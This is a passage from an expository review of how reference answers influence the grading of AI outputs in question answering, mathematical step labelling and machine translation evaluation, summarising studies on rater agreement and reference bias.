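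The dataset had up to five reference answers per question, but exact matching still missed many correct answers. Compared with exact matching, accepting "definitely correct" answers raised the systems' accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points, and also accepting "possibly correct" ones raised it by 14 to 26 points. One leading system scored 53.9% with exact matching, 67.4% with "definitely correct" answers added, and 79.9% with "possibly correct" answers added too.

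The raters agreed fairly well on whether an answer was definitely correct (Cohen's kappa of 0.71), less well on whether it was at least possibly correct (0.53), and poorly on whether the question was ambiguous (0.23). For example, "who has the most superbowl rings" could refer to a player, a team or anyone, including coaches. The three raters gave "Pittsburgh Steelers" three different labels, and two of them called "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. On the half of the questions that seemed unambiguous, counting possibly correct answers as correct added only 1 to 4 points, so most of the difference between the two definitions came from ambiguous questions.

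Giving raters a set of references does not fully solve this problem. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two authors judged whether each response contained at least one of the listed answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on a set of trivia questions and 0.75 on a set of ambiguous ones.

### How the instruction decides the verdict

Judging whether an answer matches the reference is a different task from judging whether it is correct, with the reference as a guide. Kansas City is a correct answer that does not match the reference, so its grade depends on which task the raters are given.

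Projects differ in how closely an answer must match the reference. The labelling rules in *xVerify* (2025) require names, places and dates to match letter for letter. The guidelines in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) allow "a valid alternative" and use the source passage to settle unclear cases. But their example of an alternative is another way of writing a name, so a rater could easily read the permission narrowly. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives its judge model a list of other acceptable answers, with instructions to give each full credit. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) prompts its judge model to check whether the answer and the reference "match exactly". These verdicts serve as training rewards, so a model can go unrewarded for a correct answer that the reference leaves out.

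Small changes in wording matter too. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and defined the terms in the general instructions. Raters were often confused about the details, and putting the precise wording in the question itself worked better. Detailed rules still leave room for judgment. For *PEDANTS* (2024), crowd workers received matching rules, each with an example, and pairs of workers disagreed on 12.1% of 6,626 answers that exact matching had rejected.

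An invented example shows how much the instruction can change a score. The question, asked in December 2026, is "When did the most recent Summer Olympics open?", and the reference is "July 2024". One model gives the more specific "26 July 2024", another the less specific "2024", and a third the outdated "23 July 2021", when the Tokyo Games opened. The second row of the table follows the guidelines in *Judging the Judges*, and the last follows EfficientQA, whose raters had to allow for the possibility that a question was asked at any time since the web began.

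| Instruction | "26 July 2024" | "2024" | "23 July 2021" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reference exactly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 3 |
| Same meaning as the reference; extra detail allowed, vaguer answers rejected | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 3 |
| Correct today, at any level of detail | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 of 3 |
| Possibly correct, whenever someone asked | Right | Right | Right | 3 of 3 |

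An answer that is more specific than the reference can be false. "28 July 2024" fits the reference "July 2024" but is wrong, and a rater who checks only against the reference would approve it. Bulian and colleagues warn that models that write their own answers, instead of copying them from a passage, can add false details of this kind. The reference can also be out of date. If it was written in 2022 and reads "July 2021", a rater told to match it must approve the Tokyo date and reject the correct one.

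Dataset writers can settle some of these cases in advance. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) dropped a general rule about significant figures and instead wrote an accepted range into the reference for each numerical answer. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, reworded 38 questions. It describes, for example, a question that asks for "total debt" from a company filing that lists several kinds of borrowing separately, so the answer depends on which kinds are included. In the Olympic example, asking about "the 2024 Summer Olympics" would make the Tokyo date plainly wrong.

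### What agreement about alignment proves

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three graduate students grade three models' answers to 300 questions, 100 from each of three datasets. The students saw the question, the reference and the answer, but not the model's name. They gave a 1 if the answer "accurately addresses the input question and aligns well with the reference answer" and a 0 otherwise. On two sets of factual questions, all three students agreed on at least 93% of each model's answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they agreed on 82% to 86%. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

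The students clearly applied the instruction in much the same way. But their agreement does not show that the rejected answers were wrong, because nobody graded the answers without the reference or checked the rejected ones independently. For example, three raters who took "aligns well" literally would all reject Kansas City and so agree perfectly.

The instruction also combines two conditions that can conflict. One TruthfulQA question asks what dreams can reveal about us, and the reference is "I have no comment". A careful summary of theories about dreams may address the question, but it does not align with a refusal to answer. Another item concerns Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon. The students accepted a version without the "a" in "one small step for a man", while the judge models rejected it. Badshah and Sajjad agree with the rejection. The students may have cared less about the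 exact wording.

The students' majority verdict then became the standard for testing judge models, which were given the same references. The models' majority verdict agreed with the students' at a kappa of up to 0.96. This is good evidence that the models can apply a reference much as these students did, but it does not show how many correct answers both groups rejected.

### Making room for other right answers

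Using multiple references is the remedy with the best evidence. Bulian and colleagues had raters compare each unmatched answer with every reference, one at a time, with about three references per question on average. For answers from the Luke model, raters accepted 54% of the answer–reference pairs, but 67% of the answers appear to have matched at least one reference. For BiDAF, the figures were 32% and 40%. With only one reference per question, a project would therefore have rejected some answers that raters accepted when shown a different reference.

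The list can combine answers from several sources. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) pooled the original references for 100 questions with the answers from every system they tested, then checked each answer against Wikipedia and other sources. Their revised scores suggest that a third or more of the errors in earlier results came from wrong or debatable references. Pooling adds only answers that the tested systems gave, so a new model may still produce a correct answer that is not on the list.

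Raters who are allowed to overrule the reference can accept correct answers that nobody anticipated. Trivia competitions already allow this. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) describes a challenge that went to a panel of judges, who accepted "endoscope" although it was more general than the expected answer. In the NQ-Open study, annotators with a search engine recognised many correct answers that the reference did not list, but they were the study's authors and had no reference in view that might have swayed them. None of these studies gave the same answers and references to two groups of raters and let only one group overrule the references.

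Such permission could also let raters accept a confident wrong answer over a correct reference, though requiring a source for each override would limit this. Judge models sometimes overrule references even without permission. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o more firmly to follow the randomly swapped references, but its loss of accuracy on the science questions shrank only from 48.7 to 34.1 points. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a judge model accepted an answer that was correct under a different reading of a vague question about *The Cat in the Hat*. The researchers counted this as the judge's only error in 30, though they admitted that the answer was hard to fault.

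A "correct but different" option would let raters record such cases without choosing between the reference and their own judgment. The existing options, "possibly correct" in EfficientQA, "maybe correct" in *Judging the Judges* and "debatable" in the work of Scales and colleagues, all indicate doubt, whereas a rater can be certain that Kansas City is in the Midwest. No study here tests the option directly, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Raters did agree well on Bulian and colleagues' questionnaire, which suggests that they can handle a judgment split into steps. A project could ask first whether the answer matches the reference and then whether it is correct, and report both scores. If 85% of 1,000 outputs match and raters call another 10% correct but different, a specialist could check those 100 and add the confirmed answers to the references.

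## Mathematics: labelling solution steps beside a worked solution

Most mathematics problems have one right final answer, so raters seldom see a correct answer that the reference leaves out. The reasoning is harder to judge because many valid methods may lead to that answer, and bad reasoning can also end with the right number.

### How step labelling works

In step labelling, a rater reads a model's solution one step at a time and marks the first wrong step. Developers use these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, or to test how well existing models find errors. A cheaper method uses a program to compare the final answer with the reference and give the whole solution a single score. That score doesn't show where a wrong solution failed, and it rewards a model for reaching the right answer even when a step is wrong.

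Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give examples of such luck in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One model calculated that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gave the correct final answer, 16.

### One problem and three solutions

For example, a rater might have to label the steps of a solution to a problem that asks how many handshakes take place when five people each shake hands once with each of the others. The reference solution counts only new handshakes. The first person shakes four hands, the second shakes three more, the third two and the fourth one, so the total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.

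The table shows three model solutions, each with two steps, and the labels they would get from raters who use the reference in different ways.

| Model's solution | Checks only the final answer | Marks any departure from the reference | Tests each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each handshake from both sides gives 5 × 4 = 20. Half of that is 10. | No error | Error in step 1 | No error |
| Each handshake involves two people. So five people make 5 × 2 = 10 handshakes. | No error | Error in step 1 | Error in step 2 |
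| Each person shakes four hands. So there are 5 × 4 = 20 handshakes. | Error somewhere | Error in step 1 | Error in step 2 |

The first solution is a valid alternative to the reference. The 5 × 2 solution reaches the right answer only by coincidence. With six people, the same reasoning gives 12 handshakes instead of the correct 15. A rater who marks every departure from the reference gives all three solutions the same label, so a model cannot learn from those labels to tell them apart.

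Problem writers can prevent some of these coincidences. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, recommends checking whether known errors give the right answer with the chosen numbers, and changing the numbers if they do. In this example, changing five people to six would be enough.

### What three projects showed their raters

Uesato and colleagues gave raters a worked solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues deliberately withheld worked solutions from their raters in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Pandit, Xu and colleagues gave raters official solutions to much harder problems in *Hard2Verify* (2025).

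| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | School word problems | MATH, a set of harder competition problems | Recent Olympiad-level problems |
| Final answer shown | Yes | Yes | As part of the official solution |
| Worked solution shown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solutions labelled | 1,560 | About 75,000 | 200 |
| Step labels | 9,856 | About 800,000 | 1,860 |

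Uesato and colleagues showed raters the problem, the GSM8K reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake". A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The researchers treated the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

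Candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions to join the project, and 21 of 91 succeeded. Two raters labelled each solution in a 20% sample. The researchers removed the work of four raters who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, along with problems that raters had flagged as ambiguous. This cut about 20% of the data and left the 1,560 solutions in the table, which cover 530 problems.

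Lightman and colleagues state in an appendix that their labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The researchers wanted to avoid biasing labellers towards one solution path, but thought the final answer could help them resolve their own misunderstandings. The released data files include a worked solution for each problem, so a reader could easily assume the labellers had seen it.

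The labelling instructions made up for some of the missing help. A good step had to be quick to check, and labellers were to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to verify it. The model therefore had to explain its steps clearly, and a "bad" label can mean that a step was poorly explained rather than wrong.

Labellers first took a screening test of 30 questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of the ten later rounds of labelling. They used the results to remove labellers whose work had become too poor and to write training material on common mistakes.

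Pandit and colleagues needed raters who could follow Olympiad proofs. Of their 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. In an initial pilot, the researchers labelled three model solutions themselves, reviewed samples with the annotators and revised the instructions. Each solution then went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review. On average, labelling a solution took 90 minutes and reviewing it took another 63. The work took more than 500 hours in total.

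Most of these problems (78.5% of the sample) were open-ended, so raters could not rely on a final answer. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own calculation was sound, and they marked a proof's conclusion wrong if the proof left out a case. By contrast, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts only false statements as errors, and a plausible claim can pass without a full justification. Two projects could therefore put the first error in different places even if their raters saw the same reference and understood the solution equally well.

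### When the final answer is wrong

Raters who know that a solution's final answer is wrong also know that it contains a mistake. Only 14.2% of the solutions in Lightman and colleagues' dataset end with the right answer, because the researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers. Their labellers therefore usually knew from the start that there was a mistake, even without a worked solution.

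Raters who have a worked solution can agree closely on where the mistake is. On the solutions that Uesato and colleagues used for training, two raters gave the same result 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. The researchers note that these figures are slightly too high because they used the same solutions to decide which raters to remove. *GRACE* (2023), which reused their instruction and also showed a reference, reports a kappa of 0.93 for two annotators on 100 solutions. Neither project measured agreement without the reference, so it is unclear how much the reference contributed.

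The best evidence that a worked solution helps comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where annotators initially worked without one. The team recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in solutions to problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. Although they did not have to solve the problems themselves, the annotators reported hesitating when they were unsure of the correct approach, and the speed and quality of their work suffered. The team then gave them reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

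That was a practical fix, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests why projects have made different choices. A rater may be able to reconstruct the argument from the model's solution on an easier problem, but may not know what a correct argument looks like on an Olympiad problem.

Labelling remained difficult even with references. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on the result, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of their four sources, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of those with errors, compared with 80.1% of those without.

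They also discarded the solutions (under 1%) in which annotators found no error but the final answer did not match the reference. The annotators may have missed a mistake in some of these, and the reference may have been wrong in others. Discarding them was a reasonable way to get clean data, but it also removed the cases most likely to expose a faulty reference.

### When the final answer is right

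A solution can match the reference's final answer and still contain a faulty step, particularly on hard problems. Among *ProcessBench* solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

Those figures come from old models, but the problem has persisted. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had former Olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection grade more than 5,000 proofs. When OpenAI's o3 gave a correct final answer, its proof was correct only 59.5% of the time, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs confirmed invalid shortcuts in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions they examined, which came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had deliberately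 filled the sample with suspicious solutions, so the overall rate is probably lower.

Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed much less on solutions of this kind, even with the worked solution in front of them. Two raters gave the same verdict on whether the reasoning was entirely correct 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, and the 0.915 was for a different task, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the raw counts also show that raters often disagreed about which solutions had errors. For the model with the most flawed reasoning, at least one rater found an error in 31.7% of solutions, while both did in 7.9%. For the best model, the figures were 6.8% and zero.

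Raters sometimes marked correct work as wrong. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as flawed despite their correct final answers. The researchers considered one of the five correct, and say the rater had objected to a blank step before the final answer.

Raters may also check the steps less carefully when they see that the final answer is right. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. It found 93.5% of reasoning errors in solutions with wrong final answers but 83% in those with right ones. This was a test of a model, and errors behind correct answers may simply be subtler, but a tired human rater could well also trust the steps because the final answer is right.

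Some projects try to prevent this through their instructions. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) tells annotators to judge every step even if the final answer is marked as correct. It also warns that the reference may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* has annotators judge the final answer and the reasoning separately, so a rater can record that the 5 × 2 handshake solution has the right answer but an error in its reasoning.

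Even expert graders with official solutions can miss errors. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. The true rate could be higher, because both judges saw the same official solution where one was available, and later also the same AI-written list of possible problems, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

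### Valid routes that the reference does not take

Uesato and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a reference can bias raters towards its own method. At first they asked annotators to mark each faulty step and write a corrected version. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. In the handshake problem, a rater might see that the 5 × 4 solution stops at 20 and replace that step with 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, when the model only needed to halve its total.

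The researchers say they checked this finding less carefully than their main results, and it concerns writing corrections rather than marking errors. But their definition of a major mistake could bias the labels in a similar way. Raters have to decide whether the solver can still reach the correct solution, and the reference shows only one way to do so. A rater who doesn't recognise another method could wrongly conclude that it won't work.

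Later projects warn raters about this. Pandit and colleagues' guidelines describe the official solution as one valid approach but possibly not the only one. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, written by the research institute INSAIT for people who grade AI-written proofs, says that any valid proof should count as correct and that the supplied solution may contain mistakes. Neither document gives evidence on how well raters follow the advice.

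Tests on judge models are also inconclusive. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, official solutions changed the accuracy of eight models by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that reference solutions and marking schemes helped models grade partial progress.

### The missing experiment

Uesato, Lightman, Pandit and their colleagues did not compare labels made with and without a worked solution. Comparing their three datasets cannot show how seeing a worked solution affects the labels, because the datasets also differ in their problems, raters, models and definitions of an error.

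A direct test could use problems that have two published solutions by different methods. For each problem, researchers would collect model outputs that include a sound solution by each method, a flawed solution with the right answer and a flawed solution with a wrong answer. Each rater would work under four conditions, assigned at random, seeing no reference, only the final answer, the first published solution or the second. No rater would grade the same output twice. A separate panel with both published solutions and plenty of time would establish the correct labels.

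Comparing raters who saw only the final answer with raters who saw a worked solution would show how much the extra steps help. The main measures would be how well raters told sound solutions from flawed ones and how often they correctly identified the first error. Reference bias would be present if raters approved a sound solution less often when the worked solution beside it used a different method. For example, some raters would see the handshake solution 5 × 4 ÷ 2 beside a reference that adds 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, and others would see it beside a reference that also divides 5 × 4 by 2.

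The experiment could also test whether knowing the answer makes raters less careful. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned study in which annotators read the reasoning with the final answer hidden, then see the answer and decide whether it follows.

With 100 problems, four solutions to each and one rater per solution in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need 1,600 gradings. Pandit and colleagues report 90 minutes per solution, so the grading would take 2,400 hours, nearly five times the labour behind *Hard2Verify*. Easier problems would take much less time to grade, but raters probably have less need of a worked solution for them.

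## Translation: does the wording of the reference sway raters?

Translation researchers have shown raters the same output beside different references, which nobody has done with worked solutions in mathematics. In source-based rating, a rater checks a Chinese–English translation against the Chinese, and so must read both languages. Reference-based rating uses an English reference instead, so raters need only English and a project can recruit far more of them. Researchers have argued since 2016 about whether reference-based rating penalises good translations for being worded differently from the reference.

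### One set of outputs, four references

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professional translators had each translated into English. The teams followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the source, but their translations still differed widely. Pairs of these translations averaged only 0.33 on Meteor, an automatic measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms.

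The researchers took machine translations of 100 of the sentences, choosing those whose similarity to the four references varied most. Twenty native English speakers, who were translators or language researchers, scored every output from 1 to 5 for how much of the reference's meaning it expressed. Five raters used each set of references. Another five, who could read Chinese, scored the same outputs against the source.

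Two raters with different references agreed slightly less than two raters with the same reference, which suggests that the choice of reference made some difference.

| Measure of agreement | Different references | Same reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| Weighted kappa (partial credit for close scores) | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.336 |
| Weighted kappa, ignoring one-point differences | 0.597 | 0.662 | 0.643 |

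The average scores differed more visibly. The same 100 outputs averaged 1.98 against the first set of references, 2.34 against the second, 2.56 against the third and 2.74 against the fourth. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters towards outputs with similar wording. Their example is the output "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference | Average score of the output |
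|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

The output is clumsy but accurate, and it scored best against the reference with the most similar wording. But the references also differ in meaning. The Chinese says that all of this is out of your control, while "not everything is up to you" implies that some of it may be. "You cannot choose yourself" could mean that you cannot pick yourself for something. Raters were asked to judge how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, so a careful rater who didn't care about wording could have given the output a 2.

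A reference translation can mislead raters by making an equally good phrase look wrong or by differing in meaning from the source. Training might teach raters to accept different wording, but it cannot help them notice a change in meaning, because they cannot read the source.

The group averages do not fit the wording explanation well. Fomicheva and Specia also scored the outputs with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference. BLEU was lowest (0.106) against the fourth set of references, which produced the highest human scores, and nearly at its highest (0.165) against the first set, which produced the lowest. If shared wording had driven the human scores, they should have been higher with the first set than with the fourth, though four groups are too few to establish a pattern.

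One result suggests that practice and fatigue affect how people use a reference. The gap in agreement between raters who saw the same reference and raters who saw different ones was smallest around the middle of the task. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that by then raters knew the task but were not yet tired, and recommend training raters and splitting the work into smaller batches.

### The argument over the statistics

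Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-examined the same data and rejected the conclusion. They objected mainly to the confidence intervals around the two kappas, 0.163 and 0.197, which had seemed narrow enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

Fomicheva and Specia used something close to bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and measuring how much the result varies. A standard bootstrap draws samples as large as the original dataset, returns each item before drawing the next, and typically repeats this about 1,000 times. The original code drew only 20 pairs of raters at a time, did not return them, and repeated this 50 times. It also reported intervals as covering 99% of the results when they covered far less. After Ma and colleagues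 corrected these errors, even the 95% intervals overlapped.

Two figures can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but the correction removed the main support for the claim of strong bias. Ma and colleagues also compared individual pairs of raters and found that sharing a reference made almost no difference to how well two people agreed. The kappas of a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair differed significantly 13% of the time, compared with 12% for two pairs of the same type, whichever type that was.

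Their argument about the average scores is weaker. Average scores differed by up to 0.76 points between the four sets of references, but by up to 0.97 between individual raters who saw the same references. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary differences in leniency could explain the gap between references.

However, the 0.97 is a difference between single raters, while the 0.76 is between averages of five raters. Averaging evens out much of the variation in leniency, so chance should make group averages differ less than individual raters do.

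We can roughly estimate how far apart the four group averages would be by chance from the spread within each group. The raters' individual averages spanned 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97 points within the four groups, or 0.77 on average. Five values from a normal distribution span about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation between raters is about 0.77/2.33 ≈ 0.33, and that of a five-rater average is about 0.33/√5 ≈ 0.15. Four such averages should span about 2.06 × 0.15 ≈ 0.3 points by chance. The actual span was two and a half times that, which would happen by chance only 1% or 2% of the time.

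The choice of reference probably shifted the scores, if Fomicheva and Specia assigned raters to groups at random, but they do not report whether they did. The shift was too small, compared with the raters' other disagreements, to change kappa much. Wording is not the obvious cause of the shift, because BLEU scores tended to be lower where human scores were higher.

### Scoring an output against its own correction

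In a new experiment, Ma and colleagues also had professional translators post-edit each machine output, working from the source without seeing any reference. A post-edit should keep the output's wording wherever it is acceptable, so raters who compare a good but unusual translation with its post-edit have little reason to mark it down.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored the outputs from 0 to 100, against an ordinary reference in one run and against the post-edit in another. The researchers removed unreliable workers, adjusted for differences in how workers used the scale, and averaged at least 15 scores per output. They used the 100 Chinese–English outputs from the earlier study and 70 English–Spanish ones.

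If raters mark down good translations for being worded differently from the reference, some outputs should score well against the post-edit and badly against the ordinary reference. If raters reward bad translations for resembling the reference, some outputs should show the reverse pattern. Ma and colleagues found very few outputs of either kind. Raters' scores against the two references correlated at 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish, while BLEU scores against the ordinary reference correlated with the post-edit ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588.

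This is good evidence that the raters were not just matching words. The Chinese–English result is especially useful because Fomicheva and Specia picked sentences where similarity to the references varied most, which should have made a strong bias easy to find.

One output in each language pair scored high against the post-edit but low against the reference. In the Chinese–English case, the reference contained a mistake, and the output lost marks for differing from it. In the Spanish case, the source "A straightforward man" was translated as "Un hombre sencillo", roughly a simple or unpretentious man, while the reference was "Un hombre sincero", a sincere man. "Straightforward" can mean either, so both translations were acceptable even though their meanings differed.

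Ma and colleagues treat these as isolated exceptions, and two outputs out of 170 do not show widespread bias. But in both cases raters gave a good translation a low score because of its reference, and a project needs to avoid this whether or not the wording is to blame.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give a similar example with the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If it is Mohan's in the reference, a rater who cannot see the source cannot tell that an output where it is Ravi's may also be right. Gain and colleagues therefore argue that correctness should be judged against the source, with the reference only as an aid.

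### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.885 means that the two sets of scores share about 78% of their variation, and 0.854 means about 73%. Random differences between raters could explain some of the rest, but Ma and colleagues describe scores collected this way as almost perfectly reliable when researchers repeat the test. If that holds for these outputs, random differences explain only a small part, and the change of reference must explain much of the remainder.

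Correlation would also stay the same if raters scored every output, say, 15 points lower when they saw an ordinary reference. Such a uniform drop would not matter for ranking systems, but it would matter for a project that accepts only translations scoring above 70.

The correlation between fair and biased scores can stay very high even when the bias changes the ranking. Suppose two systems are equally good, and fair scores for their sentences have a standard deviation of 1. One system phrases things like the references and gains 0.1 on every sentence, while the other loses 0.1. The correlation between fair and biased scores is 1/√(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. Yet the first system appears better by 0.2 standard deviations, which can be enough to change the ranking when systems are close in quality.

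Many errors are also visible without any reference. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators rate English–Portuguese machine translations without the source or a reference, then again with the source a week later. In the test of a single system, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the source and 3.8 with it. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333 errors they analysed could be detected from the translation alone. In a text about the Great Wall of China, for example, a system used three different Portuguese words for "wall", including the one for the wall of a room.

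The test had only 124 sentences, and its raters could read the whole document. But it helps explain why scores correlate so well across different references. Bad grammar and inconsistent terms lower a score whatever the rater compares the text with. The reference matters more when an output reads well but may mistranslate the source, and such outputs have become more common as systems have improved.

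There is also some evidence on whole systems. *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, a 2019 paper, reports a correlation of 0.90 between the source-based and target-based scores that professional translators gave to English–German systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the two sets of scores could still disagree substantially. An interval that wide implies that only about eight systems took part.

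### Raters who saw the source and raters who saw the reference

A larger comparison came from the 2017 round of the annual translation system contest run by the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). Cettolo, Federico and colleagues explain in *Overview of the IWSLT 2017 Evaluation Campaign* that the organisers added rating against the source text because a reference can contain errors or differ greatly in sentence structure from a good output. The drawback was that they needed bilingual raters.

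*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) analysed the results for nine systems on 603 sentences from TED talks, translated from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Bilingual linguists had scored the outputs while seeing either the source or a reference. Nine professional translators, working from the source, had also post-edited the outputs, so each sentence had nine post-edits.

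The researchers measured how many edits it would take to turn each output into another version of the sentence, relative to that version's length. They did this for the closest of the nine post-edits, the output's own post-edit, and the separate reference that the reference-based raters saw. They then correlated these edit rates with the human scores. The correlations are all negative because worse translations need more edits, but the table omits the minus signs.

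| Version used to count edits | Dutch–German: source-based scores | Dutch–German: reference-based scores | Romanian–Italian: source-based scores | Romanian–Italian: reference-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of nine post-edits | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Output's own post-edit | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Separate reference | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Source-based scores follow the post-edits more closely than reference-based scores do, which Bentivogli and colleagues take as a sign of reference bias. But the source-based raters and the post-editors both saw the source, so they may agree only because they had the same information. The reference-based raters might have been less well informed without being biased.

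The last row of the table partly answers this. In both language pairs, the reference-based raters' scores followed similarity to the separate reference much more closely than the source-based scores did. A lack of information alone should have made their scores correlate less with all three edit counts, so the reference did influence them.

It is unclear whether wording was the reason. If a reference leaves out part of the source, a complete output needs extra edits to match it, and a careful rater will also notice the difference in meaning. A better test would take outputs that source-based raters scored equally and check whether reference-based raters preferred the ones closer to the reference. A bilingual reader could then check whether the references for those sentences kept the source's meaning. Bentivogli and colleagues do not report this analysis, although their dataset contains the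 scores needed for the first step.

The contest results also show that two methods can correlate highly and still rank different systems first. Slides from IWSLT (2017) give average scores for twelve Romanian–Italian systems under both methods, and the two sets of averages correlate at about 0.98. But the source-based raters ranked a Kyoto University system first, while the reference-based raters ranked it third and a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology system first. The winner also changed for German–Dutch. Nobody repeated either method with new raters, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

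Raters were also stricter when they had a reference. The Karlsruhe system that won the reference-based Romanian–Italian ranking averaged 59.9 out of 100 when raters worked from the reference and 74.4 when they worked from the source.

### Post-edits as references

The same data show how much an ordinary reference exaggerates a system's errors if any difference counts as a mistake. For Dutch–German, the edits needed to match the separate reference came to 66.1% of its length, compared with 30.0% for the output's own post-edit and 23.8% for the closest of the nine post-edits. For Romanian–Italian, the figures were 61.6%, 31.3% and 23.6%. Using a correction of the output as the reference therefore removed about half of the apparent errors.

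Bentivogli and colleagues found that an output's own post-edit was the single closest version to it for only about a third of sentences and tied with another post-edit for another third. For the rest, a post-edit of a different system's output was closer, so translators had probably changed more than they needed to.

Six or seven post-edits of other systems' outputs gave edit counts as low as a post-edit of the system's own output, so a project does not have to correct every output of every new system. Some projects could also get post-edits cheaply, because translation companies produce them in their ordinary work.

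Post-edits could also reduce the need for bilingual raters. Someone who reads both languages corrects an output once, then any number of people who read only the target language can score it. Ma and colleagues worked this way, with one post-edit and at least 15 crowd ratings per output. How much this helps depends on how many ratings a project needs, since the person who corrected the output could also score it.

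The main risk is that the post-editor misses an error that reads well, so the error appears in both the output and its reference. A reference written from scratch is more likely to expose it.

### Claims that machines match human translators

The choice of method matters most when machine and human translations are close in quality. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached the level of professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the two kinds of translation.

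They chose source-based rating to avoid reference bias, and cited the stricter scores from IWSLT as evidence that references influence raters. Bilingual crowd workers saw the Chinese source and one translation at a time, and scored how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The translations came from several machines and from three human sources.

| Translation | Average score out of 100 |
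|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human post-edit of Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| Official reference from the 2017 contest | 62.1 |

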